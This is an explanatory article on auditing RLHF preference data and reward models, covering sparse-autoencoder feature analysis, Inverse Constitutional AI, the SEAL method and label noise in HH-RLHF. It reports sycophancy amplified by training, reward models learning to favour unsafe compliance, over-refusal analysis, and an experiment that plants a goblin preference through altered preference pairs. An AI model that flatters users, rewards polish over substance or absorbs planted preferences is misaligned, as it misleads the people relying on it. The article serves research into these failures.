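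*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences from its expressed preferences. Measurable preferences are the features that differ between the two responses in its pairs, and expressed preferences are the features that predict which response won. For example, if one response recommends a cheap hotel and the other a luxury hotel, the pair can be used to measure a preference about price. If the response recommending the cheap hotel wins most such pairs, the dataset expresses a preference for cheaper hotels.

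### What the pairs can measure

A model cannot learn a value from preference pairs that never differ on it. Suppose a developer wants to know whether people prefer secular or traditional advice, but every pair contains either two secular responses or two traditional ones. The labellers never choose between secular and traditional advice, so collecting more labels for pairs like these won't show which they prefer.

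The mathematics of training leads to the same conclusion. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss brings the model's predicted preferences as close as possible to the data's, averaged over the comparisons in the dataset. Comparisons that never occur don't enter the average. The reward model will still score secular and traditional responses differently, but those differences will come from its pretraining or from other features it has learned to reward.

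How developers generate the responses heavily affects what a dataset can measure. For two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion at all. Community Alignment used a single model to write four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or a tight budget. A developer can check how responses differ before paying for any labels, because the check needs only the responses.

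### From pairs to a list of features

Movva and colleagues first convert each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. They then subtract one embedding from the other to represent how the two responses differ, but no single number in the result has a clear meaning.

They therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. An autoencoder is a small neural network that converts its input into a new set of numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. In a sparse autoencoder, most of these numbers are zero for any given input, which encourages each one to represent a single recurring kind of difference. This one has 32 such numbers, called features, and about four are nonzero for any one pair. A positive value means response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means response B does.

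The number of features is a judgement call. Increasing it from 32 to 128 raised the number of distinct features the autoencoder found in Community Alignment from 24 to 72. But across the datasets, a larger share of the features were redundant or hard to describe, and the labels became no easier to predict.

A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the feature in a short phrase, such as "uses emojis". To check the phrase, another model reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits it better. Movva and colleagues kept a feature only if these marks correlated significantly with its values, and on average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. This test is fairly easy to pass, since a correlation of about 0.18 is significant with 300 pairs, even after correcting for 32 tests. An analyst should read some of the pairs before relying on a description.

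The last step is a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature affects the chance of winning:

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × length difference)

Increasing the feature by one standard deviation adds β to the log-odds that A wins, which multiplies the odds by exp(β). (Movva and colleagues mistakenly write that exp(β) multiplies the log-odds.) In Community Alignment, for example, writing in prose instead of a list has an average β of −0.37. Since exp(−0.37) is 0.69, a one-standard-deviation increase in this feature lowers a 50% chance of winning to 41%.

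The regression includes length because longer responses often win, which can make features that are more common in longer responses look preferred. Suppose the longer response wins 70% of the time whatever its format, and the response with headings is the longer one in 80% of pairs. Responses with headings will then win 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%, or 62% of the time, even if nobody cares about headings. Controlling for length removes this effect. However, each regression contains only one feature besides length, so when two features often occur together, both can appear to explain the same wins.

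### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues tested whether the features capture what matters by using all of them together to predict the labels and comparing the result with a trained reward model. Averaged over five datasets, the features had an AUC (the AUROC described earlier) of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, where guessing gives 0.5.

The gap between the features and the reward model varies widely by dataset. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own requests, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the features capture nearly everything that the reward model does. On HH-RLHF, the features scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, so a reward model trained on that dataset is learning a good deal that the features don't capture. Part of this may be whether the response suits the prompt, because the embeddings cover only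 the responses.

Some Community Alignment annotators explained why they chose a response. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in each pair of responses, and 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature. When the comparison used features that were not active in the pair, 33.3% matched. The difference is good evidence that the features reflect things annotators noticed. It's weaker evidence about what they liked, because an explanation counted as a match whether it praised or criticised the feature.

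### What annotators favoured

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions. They report each effect as the change in response A's win rate between pairs where A has more of the feature and pairs where response B does, with length held constant. Because the order of the responses is random, an effect of −31 points means that the response with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the other wins about 65.5%.

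| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
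| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

The LMArena result reflects more than impatience with needless refusals. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response had usually declined a toxic or sexual request and the other had complied, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Responses that avoided sexual content also lost 14 points, and the effect remained after Movva and colleagues removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal. People who ask for such material naturally prefer the model that provides it, so their votes, though sincere, are a poor guide to what a developer should want.

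The sustainability result shows why annotators' values shouldn't be inferred from the numbers alone. About 75% of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. In one pair, a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response urged them to rent or buy second-hand for environmental reasons. The annotators probably disliked irrelevant advice. A reward model trained on their choices might penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

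HH-RLHF's penalty for expressing uncertainty carries a similar risk. Annotators may reasonably have wanted an answer where one was possible, but a model could learn never to admit doubt. Movva and colleagues note that earlier research found that training on this dataset makes models more overconfident.

An average can also hide disagreement between annotators. Community Alignment's annotators strongly prefer lists to prose overall, but an estimated 18% of them prefer prose. They differed more on this feature than on any other.

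### When developers mix datasets

Developers often combine several preference datasets, but one dataset can reward a feature that another penalises. Movva and colleagues used a language model to look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it on HH-RLHF. A critical stance that emphasised harms helped a response on Reddit and hurt it in Community Alignment.

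The refusal figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of mixing datasets. Suppose a developer worried about LMArena's effect on safety adds an equal number of pairs from HH-RLHF. For simplicity, we treat engaging with a harmful request as the opposite of refusing it. In LMArena, 16% of pairs differ in whether the response refuses, and the refusing response wins 34.5% of them. In HH-RLHF, 9% differ, and the refusing response wins 57%. In the mixture, the refusing response wins (16 × 34.5% + 9 × 57%) / 25, or about 43%, of the pairs that differ.

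The mixture therefore still rewards compliance, but less strongly. The developer would need nearly four HH-RLHF pairs for every LMArena pair to cancel the effect, and the data would then favor neither refusal nor compliance, which is not what the developer wanted.

This calculation assumes that the reward model can't distinguish between the datasets. But its input includes the prompt, so it might learn to favour refusals on requests that resemble HH-RLHF's and compliance on those that resemble LMArena's. The trained model's caution would then depend on the request's style as well as its danger.

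### Flipping 1,000 labels

Because the method gives each pair a value for every feature, an analyst can find the pairs responsible for an unwanted preference and change them. Movva and colleagues ranked the LMArena pairs by the strength of the refusal feature. They swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of the top-ranked pairs so that the refusal won, then trained a small reward model on the corrected data.

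They tested it on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model gives the best response the highest score. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing would give 25%. The "+37%" in the paper's abstract is this gain in percentage points. Accuracy on the other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

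This is stronger evidence than the regression because Movva and colleagues changed the labels and observed a change in the reward model. The original score, far below chance, shows that LMArena's votes had taught the reward model to prefer unsafe answers. But at 46.2%, the corrected model still got most of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers didn't train a policy on its rewards. Flipping many more labels might also cause harm, since pairs further down the ranking may include refusals that voters were right to reject.

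The same votes determine LMArena's public ranking of models. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings after flipping 1,000 labels, the ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some models had evidently lost points for declining requests they should have declined.

### Compressing labels into written principles

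An older method expresses the preferences in the data as rules. In constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to label pairs. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from existing labels and looks for a short list of principles that would reproduce them.

Their procedure starts with a language model that reads each pair and its label and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. For every pair, the language model then classifies each remaining principle as favouring A, favouring B or not relevant. Findeis and colleagues discard principles that apply to less than 10% of pairs and rank the rest by the number of labels they predict correctly minus the number they predict incorrectly.

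This ranking balances accuracy against coverage. In PRISM, preferring the response with a numbered list applied to 17.7% of pairs and matched the label in 71.6% of those. Preferring the overly long response applied to 96.9% of pairs and matched the label in 57.7% of those. In 1,000 pairs, the list principle would get about 127 right and 50 wrong, a net gain of roughly 76. The length principle ranks higher because it would get about 559 right and 410 wrong, a net gain of 149.

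To test a finished list of principles, Findeis and colleagues give it to a language model and ask the model to label pairs it hasn't seen. This tests the list only if the model wouldn't have chosen the same labels anyway. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs labelled by people, GPT-4o did about as well without principles as with them. When the researchers reversed all the labels, GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed labels was 27% without principles and 66% with principles derived from 65 of the reversed pairs. The principles had clearly captured something about the labels, but they left about a third of the choices unexplained.

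Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking the top ten features from each on five datasets. After controlling for length, 43 of the 50 features from their method significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 from the older method, Inverse Constitutional AI. The older method also missed LMArena's preference for unsafe responses. However, Movva and colleagues were evaluating their own method, and by only one criterion. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the older method contributed more significant features when both sets were included in the same regression.

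Written principles still have the advantage that an analyst can compare them with the developer's specification line by line. If the specification calls for brevity and the data yields the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy", the labels contradict the specification. Autoencoder features tend to be more specific, which makes them better for finding the pairs to inspect or relabel.

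### Where a feature is rewarded

A single effect for a whole dataset can be misleading if people want different things from different prompts. Suppose refusals win 80% of 500 pairs with dangerous requests and 20% of 500 pairs with harmless ones. These preferences are close to ideal, but refusals win half of the pairs overall, so the regression would show no preference, just as it would if annotators had chosen at random.

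Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, address this by tying features of responses to the prompts on which they win. They also use a sparse autoencoder, but they train it on a language model's internal activity, so its features represent concepts that the model already uses. They group prompts with similar features, group response features that tend to change together, and calculate for each combination:

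effect = average (chosen − rejected) on these prompts − average (chosen − rejected) on all other prompts

A large positive effect for refusals on harmless advice questions would suggest that the data teaches over-refusal. Subtracting the second average removes differences that occur across all prompts, such as those caused by chosen responses being longer. But it also gives an effect of zero to any feature rewarded equally on every prompt, so an analyst needs the overall average as well.

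A companion analysis groups pairs by what both responses discuss, then looks for groups in which the winning responses have more of a given feature than winners in other groups do.

To check both analyses, Bhalla and colleagues applied them to Dolci, an open preference dataset, then trained a model on it with direct preference optimisation and compared the model's responses before and after training. The analysis that started from responses explained 90% of the variation in how much the features changed (an R² of 0.9). The one that started from prompts explained 58%, partly because many prompt groups each contain only about 0.1% of the data. The comparison used prompts from Dolci itself, so the predictions may be less accurate for other requests.

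One prediction was that training on Dolci would make models more likely to comply with unsafe requests. Four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters did refuse harmful requests less often after this training. They also refused fewer harmless ones, so the data had made them more compliant in general. The prompt-based analysis found narrower problems, such as invented links in answers on sensitive subjects and flattering answers to people with speculative theories of physics.

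### Sycophancy in the labels

Well before these tools existed, researchers suspected that preference labels encouraged sycophancy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) summarise the early evidence in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in several commercial assistants, then examined existing human preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views.

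Training can greatly amplify even a slight bias of this kind. The policy that best satisfies the training objective multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward / β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose labellers choose the agreeable response 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2, and β is 0.1. The policy then multiplies the odds of an agreeable response by exp(2), or about 7.4, so a model that originally agreed with users' mistakes 30% of the time would agree with them 76% of the time after training.

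Real training usually stops short of that optimum, and agreeable responses differ from others in more than one way. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Shapira and colleagues have analysed this amplification formally. To a first approximation, sycophancy grows if responses that endorse the user's belief receive a higher average reward than those that don't.

Later evidence suggests that labels are only part of the cause. Bhalla and colleagues' model already scored high on several sycophancy tests before preference training, which changed the scores only slightly. Beyond the physics questions, they found few clearly sycophantic examples in Dolci. Penalising sycophancy during preference training only brought it back to roughly its earlier level, and a heavier penalty reduced the model's general abilities instead. Whether human labels make sycophancy worse probably depends on the dataset,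 since reactions to criticism on Reddit and in Community Alignment were opposite.

An analyst looking for sycophancy should use a method that takes the prompt into account, because sycophancy depends on how the response relates to what the user said. Movva and colleagues' autoencoder takes only the responses as input. Without the user's claim, "You're right, the capital is Sydney" looks like any other confident answer.

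### Why correlations are enough for a model to learn from

None of these methods can show why annotators chose as they did. Findeis and colleagues note that several different lists of principles may fit the same labels equally well. Some of their lists for AlpacaEval included a preference for redundant responses, which annotators probably weren't following consciously. The cause may also lie outside the text. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators who work under sustained stress might come to reward different responses. This hypothesis is untested, but if it's right, annotators under the same pressure would shift together, and checking their agreement wouldn't reveal the shift.

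The annotators' reasons matter less, however, for predicting the model's behaviour. A reward model can lower its loss by rewarding any feature that predicts which answer people chose. In the earlier example, it could reward formality even though people chose the formal answers for their content.

Bhalla and colleagues demonstrated this with preferences that nobody held. They rewrote training examples for 5% of prompts so that the responses mentioned goblins, and added preference pairs in which the goblin version won. The resulting model discussed goblins in about half of its answers to standard test questions. Because they altered the fine-tuning examples as well as the preference pairs, the pairs alone may not account for the whole effect.

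We can't tell from a correlation which of several related features the model will learn. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning one formatting habit, such as bold text, other habits such as tables and emojis usually became rarer too. The model, or the tool used to detect the habit, seems to have grouped them into one broader style.

The sustainability pairs have the same ambiguity. Their labels are consistent with penalising irrelevant advice and with penalising environmental advice, so a reward model could learn either. An analyst could distinguish the two by adding pairs in which the user asks for green options, or by examining how a trained reward model scores responses to such requests.

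## Measuring what a reward model learned: the SEAL method

To find out what a reward model learned, an analyst has to score responses with the trained model and see which features raise the score, because preference data can show only what the model might learn. *SEAL* (Systematic Error Analysis for Value ALignment), by Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), sets out a procedure for doing this.

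The procedure uses two reward models, one trained without a given preference dataset and one trained with it. Both models score every response in the dataset, and a language model labels the features of each response. The analyst then estimates how many points each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward, and counts the pairs on which the model trained with the dataset still disagrees with the human choice. The analyst also rewrites some responses to test whether changing their style reverses the scores.

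### The dataset, the models and the labels

Revel and colleagues applied the procedure to 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset discussed earlier. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) describes how crowdworkers produced it. For the helpful part, they asked a model for advice or assistance and picked the more helpful of two responses. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of two, which became the rejected response. The crowdworkers had no explicit guidelines for this part on what counted as harm.

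The reward models came from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. *reward-model-deberta-v3-large* (2023) dates from January and was trained on three datasets of web answers, summaries and synthetic instructions. *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023) followed on 1 February, with HH-RLHF added to its training data. Both models are old and small, with 435 million parameters each, about a sixteenth as many as the smallest of the four models in Bhalla and colleagues' refusal tests. The results below illustrate the method but provide little evidence about the reward models developers use now.

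The two models are also not a controlled experiment. OpenAssistant released them separately, so other training settings may have changed along with the data.

Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each conversation by answering questions about the last response, such as whether it was harmless or eloquent. They first tried a scale from 1 to 3, but GPT-4 Turbo used it inconsistently, so most of the final labels are true or false. Two of the 19 features, helpfulness and harmlessness, were target features, the properties that training is meant to reward. The other 17 were spoiler features, which the reward model may reward even though training was not meant to. They include eloquence, a positive tone and creativity.

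Whether a feature counts as a target or a spoiler depends on the standard the analyst chooses. Revel and colleagues count honesty as a spoiler, but *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's paper on the dataset, reports that the company told crowdworkers to reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. By that standard, honesty is a target, and a reward model that ignores it has failed.

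### How many points a feature is worth

The feature imprint is the change in reward associated with a feature when the other measured features are held constant. Revel and colleagues estimate it with a linear regression:

reward = prompt effect + sum of (imprint × feature label) + error

Each feature label is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The prompt effect is a separate constant for each pair. It's needed because rewards are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, and because some topics may attract both low scores and harmful responses. Since each pair contains just two responses, subtracting one from the other removes the constant:

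reward gap = sum of (imprint × difference in feature label) + error

A pair therefore helps to estimate the imprint of harmlessness only if GPT-4 Turbo labeled one response harmless and the other harmful, because otherwise the difference in that feature is zero.

The table gives some of the imprints before and after training on HH-RLHF. Tone has three levels, so its imprint is the change from negative to neutral or from neutral to positive.

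| Feature of the response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| More positive tone | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Breaks someone's privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |

The Bradley-Terry formula turns these points into predicted choices. If two responses differ only in that one is harmless, the earlier model predicts that people would choose the harmless one 30% of the time, and the later model predicts 89%. For eloquence, the prediction falls from 80% to 69%.

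Comparing points across two reward models assumes that both use the same scale. The change in harmlessness doesn't depend on this assumption, because its sign changed. The fall in eloquence could partly reflect a different scale, but eloquence also fell relative to helpfulness, from about 1.8 times as much reward before training to 0.75 times afterwards.

Tone didn't. In the later model, moving two steps from a negative to a positive tone adds 1.53 points, while helpfulness adds 1.08. If the effects add up, an unhelpful response with a positive tone will score higher than a helpful one with a negative tone.

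Adding up the imprints also helps explain results that look strange in isolation. A needless refusal gains 0.61 for refusing but gives up the 1.08 for being helpful, a net loss of 0.47, so the reward for refusing shouldn't encourage over-refusal. When the request is dangerous, a refusal gains 0.61 for refusing and 2.09 for being harmless, while a helpful but harmful answer gains 1.08. On these figures, the model rewards refusals roughly where it should. Coherence has a negative imprint, but coherent responses are usually also more helpful and eloquent, and the model rewards both, so the imprint doesn't show that the model prefers rambling text.

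A feature can have a large imprint and still decide few pairs. GPT-4 Turbo called 94.2% of chosen responses and 89.5% of rejected ones harmless, a difference of only 4.7 points. Multiplying that difference by the imprint gives harmlessness a contribution of about 0.10 to the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses. Helpfulness contributes 0.09, tone 0.06 and eloquence 0.05, so the two stylistic features together contribute about as much as either target.

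### The reward-shift angle

Revel and colleagues also measure how training changed the scores of each pair. They treat a pair's two rewards as a point on a graph, with the chosen response's reward on the horizontal axis and the rejected response's on the vertical. An arrow runs from the origin to that point, and the reward shift θ is the angle between the arrow before training and the arrow after it:

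cos θ = (c₁c₂ + r₁r₂) / (√(c₁² + r₁²) × √(c₂² + r₂²))

Here c is the chosen response's reward, r is the rejected response's, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after.

Suppose the rewards are (−1, −0.8) before training and (0.5, −1.2) after it. The model originally scored the rejected response higher, and training corrected this. The numerator is −0.5 + 0.96 = 0.46. The vectors' lengths are about 1.28 and 1.30, and their product is about 1.66, so the cosine is about 0.276 and the angle is about 74 degrees.

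An angle calculated this way always lies between 0 and 180 degrees, yet the paper discusses positive and negative shifts without stating, in the main text or the appendices, how to assign the sign. Counting counterclockwise turns as positive fits the discussion, and the sign of c₁r₂ − r₁c₂ then gives the sign of the shift. In the example, this expression is 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6, which is positive, so the shift is +74 degrees.

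Regressing these angles on the features gave mostly sensible results. A harmless chosen response was associated with a shift of about +8 degrees, and a harmless rejected response with a shift of about −9 degrees. But a helpful rejected response was associated with a small positive shift, which should mean that the pair moved towards the human choice, even though such pairs were more likely to end up misaligned.

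The angle itself may be the cause. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes no preference, but changes the angle. If we add 3 to all four rewards in the example, the arrows run to (2, 2.2) and (3.5, 1.8). The model still corrects the same mistake by the same margin, but the shift is now 20.5 degrees clockwise, or −20.5. A positive angle means improvement only when both rewards are negative, which Revel and colleagues found for 53% of pairs after training. Both rewards were positive for another 28%, where a small positive angle means the model got worse. Revel and colleagues noticed the reversal and suggest that the affected pairs have positive rewards.

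The change in the gap between the chosen and rejected rewards is a simpler measure that avoids the problem. The gap grew by 1.9, from −0.2 before training to 1.7 after it, and adding a constant to the rewards doesn't affect that growth. An analyst who repeats the study should use this measure.

### Counting the pairs the model still gets "wrong"

Alignment resistance is the share of preference pairs on which a trained reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one. Comparing the two models sorts the pairs into four groups:

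| Group | Before training | After training | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became aligned | Disagrees with the human choice | Agrees | 26% |
| Stayed aligned | Agrees | Agrees | 48% |
| Stayed misaligned | Disagrees | Disagrees | 18% |
| Reversed | Agrees | Disagrees | 8% |

The last two groups add up to a resistance of 26% of all the pairs, although Revel and colleagues write in their abstract that they observed it in "portions of the dataset" where the labelling model disagreed with people. By coincidence, the share of pairs that became aligned is also 26%.

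Training raised overall agreement from 57% to 74%, but this net gain understates how much changed. It corrected 59% of the pairs that had been misaligned (26% of all pairs, out of 44%) and reversed about 14% of those that had been aligned (8% of all pairs, out of 56%).

These pairs come from the later model's training dataset, so the model may have memorised some of the answers. On pairs held out of training, OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback* gives an accuracy of 69.25% for the later model and 55.62% for the earlier one. The later model's resistance on new pairs was therefore about 31%, which is the better estimate of how it treats unfamiliar responses.

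Revel and colleagues report resistance of 49% on the web answers and 66% on the summaries, but OpenAssistant's accuracies for both models, on the same page, imply roughly 38% and 28%. They mention a small discrepancy and suggest that OpenAssistant shortened its inputs differently. However, a resistance of 66% would mean the model did much worse than chance on a task it had trained for. An error in how someone read or processed the data seems more likely, and the two reported figures shouldn't be used until someone has repeated the calculation.

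### Which features go with resistance

Another regression relates resistance to the features of both responses. Resistance was more common when the rejected response was eloquent, helpful, harmless or positive in tone, and when the chosen response was insulting, sexually explicit or manipulative. Revel and colleagues conclude that the reward model mostly learned desirable features, and that resistance occurs when the rejected response is too good or the chosen one too bad.

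That pattern was almost bound to appear, because a model that rewards eloquence will more often prefer an eloquent rejected response, whether or not it should. The effect sizes are more informative, but the paper reports them unclearly. It describes the regression as logistic. If so, the coefficient of 0.117 for an eloquent rejected response multiplies the odds of resistance by 1.12, which would raise resistance from 26% to about 28%.

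The standard errors, which measure how much chance could have moved each estimate, don't fit this description. With 160,800 pairs, a logistic regression would give a standard error of at least about 0.012 for eloquence, but the appendix reports 0.003. An ordinary linear regression would give a figure close to 0.003. If Revel and colleagues ran one, the coefficient means a rise of 11.7 percentage points, from 26% to nearly 38%. The effect has the same direction under either regression, but it would be about five times as large under the linear one.

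### Whose mistake is it?

Resistance counts disagreements but doesn't show what caused them. To look for the cause, Revel and colleagues derived a third opinion from GPT-4 Turbo's labels. If GPT-4 Turbo had labeled only one response helpful, they took that response as its preference. If the two were equally helpful, they took the harmless one, and if the labels matched on both features, they recorded a tie.

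GPT-4 Turbo's preference matched the human choice on 86% of the pairs that stayed aligned, 74% of those that became aligned, 47% of those that reversed and 34% of those that stayed misaligned. Ties made up 73% of all pairs, so these rates can cover only the remaining 27%. Among those, when the reward model persistently disagreed with the human choice, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the reward model about two-thirds of the time.

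One explanation is that the human labels are noisy, so both models can tell which response is better but the crowdworker chose the other one. Another is that the two models share a bias. Both learned from large bodies of text, and both may mistake a polished or cheerful response for a good one when the crowdworker did not. On 100 disputed pairs, GPT-4 Turbo would agree with 34% of the human labels if crowdworkers had mislabelled 66 pairs and it judged every pair correctly, or if crowdworkers had labelled every pair correctly and the same attractive feature fooled both models on 66.

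Revel and colleagues ranked helpfulness above harmlessness, the other target feature, for every pair. This complicates the comparison a little, because crowdworkers on the harmless part of the dataset had to pick the more harmful response and ignore everything else. If a harmless refusal beat a helpful but dangerous answer, the ranking rule records a disagreement between GPT-4 Turbo and the crowdworker, even though the crowdworker followed instructions. The reward model rewards harmlessness more than helpfulness, so it would usually score the refusal higher, as the crowdworker did, and the pair would count as aligned. This mismatch probably lowers the 86% more than the 34%, so it can't explain the contrast between them.

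True-or-false labels produce many ties even when responses differ, since two responses can both be helpful when one is much better. The ties are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that many pairs contain nearly indistinguishable responses. Revel and colleagues interpret the ties this way, and their own reading of some pairs supports that interpretation. GPT-4 Turbo called 78.2% of chosen and 70.3% of rejected responses helpful. If the labels within each pair were unrelated, the two responses would still match on helpfulness 61% of the time, on harmlessness 85% of the time, and on both about 52% of the time. Similarity between the responses is needed to explain only the rise from 52% to the observed 73%.

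### How noisy are the labels?

There is good independent evidence that HH-RLHF contains many doubtful labels. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and had not filtered the workers by label quality. For comparison, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites 72.6% agreement among labellers at OpenAI.

We can turn 63% into a rough error rate. If every pair has a right answer, and researchers and crowdworkers each miss it independently a share e of the time, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

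agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 63% gives an e of about 25%. A perfect reward model would then disagree with about a quarter of the human labels, so its resistance would be close to the 26% that Revel and colleagues measured. If the researchers were always right, crowdworkers would be wrong 37% of the time, and a perfect model's resistance would be higher. However, Anthropic expected its crowdworkers to have improved during the project, so the 63% may not apply to the whole dataset.

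A lower resistance score isn't always better, because a reward model that had memorised every label, including the wrong ones, would have a resistance of zero.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) gives a higher estimate of the noise. It used Cleanlab, software that looks for probable labelling errors, which flagged 38.97% of HH-RLHF. This figure should be discounted heavily, because Cleanlab examined 321,600 samples, twice the number of pairs, and so evidently judged each response separately. The label "chosen" describes a comparison. A mediocre answer can be correctly labelled "chosen" against a terrible one and "rejected" against a good one, so software that evaluates it alone may flag a correct label. The results for other datasets are consistent with this explanation. Cleanlab flagged under 7% of the samples in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback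 and PKU-SafeRLHF, which rate responses on a scale, but 47.77% of those in SHP, another dataset of comparisons.

*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorts HH-RLHF pairs by a reward model's loss on them and trains new reward models on different parts. Models trained on the lower-loss half learned faster and predicted preferences better than those trained on the higher-loss half. A resisted pair always has a loss of at least 0.69, so pairs like those in SEAL's last two groups would mostly fall into the higher-loss half. Such pairs seem to teach a reward model little of general use. Noisy labels could explain this, but so could correct labels on difficult pairs, particularly if the test pairs come from the same crowdworkers and contain the same easy patterns.

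Some disagreements have no right answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that annotators often disagree because their perspectives differ, rather than because of simple noise. Ideally, a reward model would give similar scores to responses that divide people, but the paper finds that standard ones often heavily favour one response. A large reward gap on a resisted pair therefore doesn't prove that the label was careless.

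Agreement between labellers also depends on the question they are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. HH-RLHF already asked separate questions in its two parts, so its low agreement must have other causes, and the missing guidelines on harm are an obvious candidate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also reports that individual annotators in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets gave inconsistent ratings.

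This evidence shows that label noise is large enough to explain the resistance, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias. The reward model gives higher scores to responses with a positive tone, and GPT-4 Turbo could have the same bias. Most likely, label noise and shared bias both contribute.

Revel and colleagues did not test how much label noise and shared bias each contribute, which would take fresh human judgements. An analyst could draw 200 pairs on which the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo both oppose the original label, remove the label, and ask several careful reviewers to choose. If the reviewers side with the models on 150 pairs, noise is the main explanation. If they instead side with the original label on 150, the models share a bias, and comparing the features of those pairs would help identify it.

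*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support human agency, offers a loose parallel. Its authors compared 468 crowdworkers' scores for 900 responses with those of OpenAI's o3. Where the crowdworkers and o3 disagreed, the authors tended to side with o3, and they suspect that the crowdworkers lacked knowledge or time. That favours the noise reading, but the authors had also designed the materials that o3 worked from, which could incline them towards its answers, and the task was different.

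### Rewriting responses to test the scores

The regressions compare responses that differ in many ways at once. For a more direct test, Revel and colleagues took a random 1% of the pairs, about 1,600, and had a small language model, Mistral 7B, reword them. They told it to change only vocabulary and grammar and to keep the meaning and intensity of every sentence. GPT-4 Turbo then labelled the new versions for helpfulness, harmlessness, coherence, eloquence and tone. They focused on pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels did not change, because any change in those pairs' scores should come from style.

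After the rewriting, the reward model agreed with the human choice on 71% of pairs, down from 74%. With 1,600 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the drop is modest but probably real, especially if both figures describe the same pairs.

The robustness scores show which changes of style did the damage. Each comes from a regression on pairs that the model had scored in line with the human choice before the rewriting and against it afterwards. The scores cover gains and losses of coherence, eloquence and positive tone in chosen and rejected responses, twelve kinds of change in all. Only two were significant, and both would survive a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests:

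| Change caused by rewriting | Reported odds ratio for misalignment |
|---|---|
| Chosen response becomes less positive | 1.13 |
| Rejected response becomes more positive | 1.12 |

The paper's text describes the second as a chosen response becoming more positive, but the symbol beside it refers to rejected responses. The symbol must be right, because the model rewards a positive tone. Suppose the model scores the chosen response 0.3 and the rejected one −0.2. The imprint predicts that rewriting the rejected response from neutral to positive would raise its score by 0.77 to 0.57, above the chosen response. Making the chosen response more positive would instead widen its lead. The paper's summary that a more positive rewrite increases misalignment is therefore true only of rejected responses.

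The odds ratios have two further problems. The coefficients in the appendix, 0.117 and 0.098, give odds ratios of 1.12 and 1.10, slightly less than the printed figures. The standard errors are also too small again for a logistic regression, this time on at most 1,600 pairs. If the regression was linear, the two changes raised the chance of misalignment by about 12 and 10 percentage points. If 5% of unaffected pairs become misaligned after rewriting, an odds ratio of 1.12 would put the figure for pairs with a more cheerful rejected response at about 5.6%, a minor increase. A linear effect would put it at about 15%, which would be a serious weakness in the reward model.

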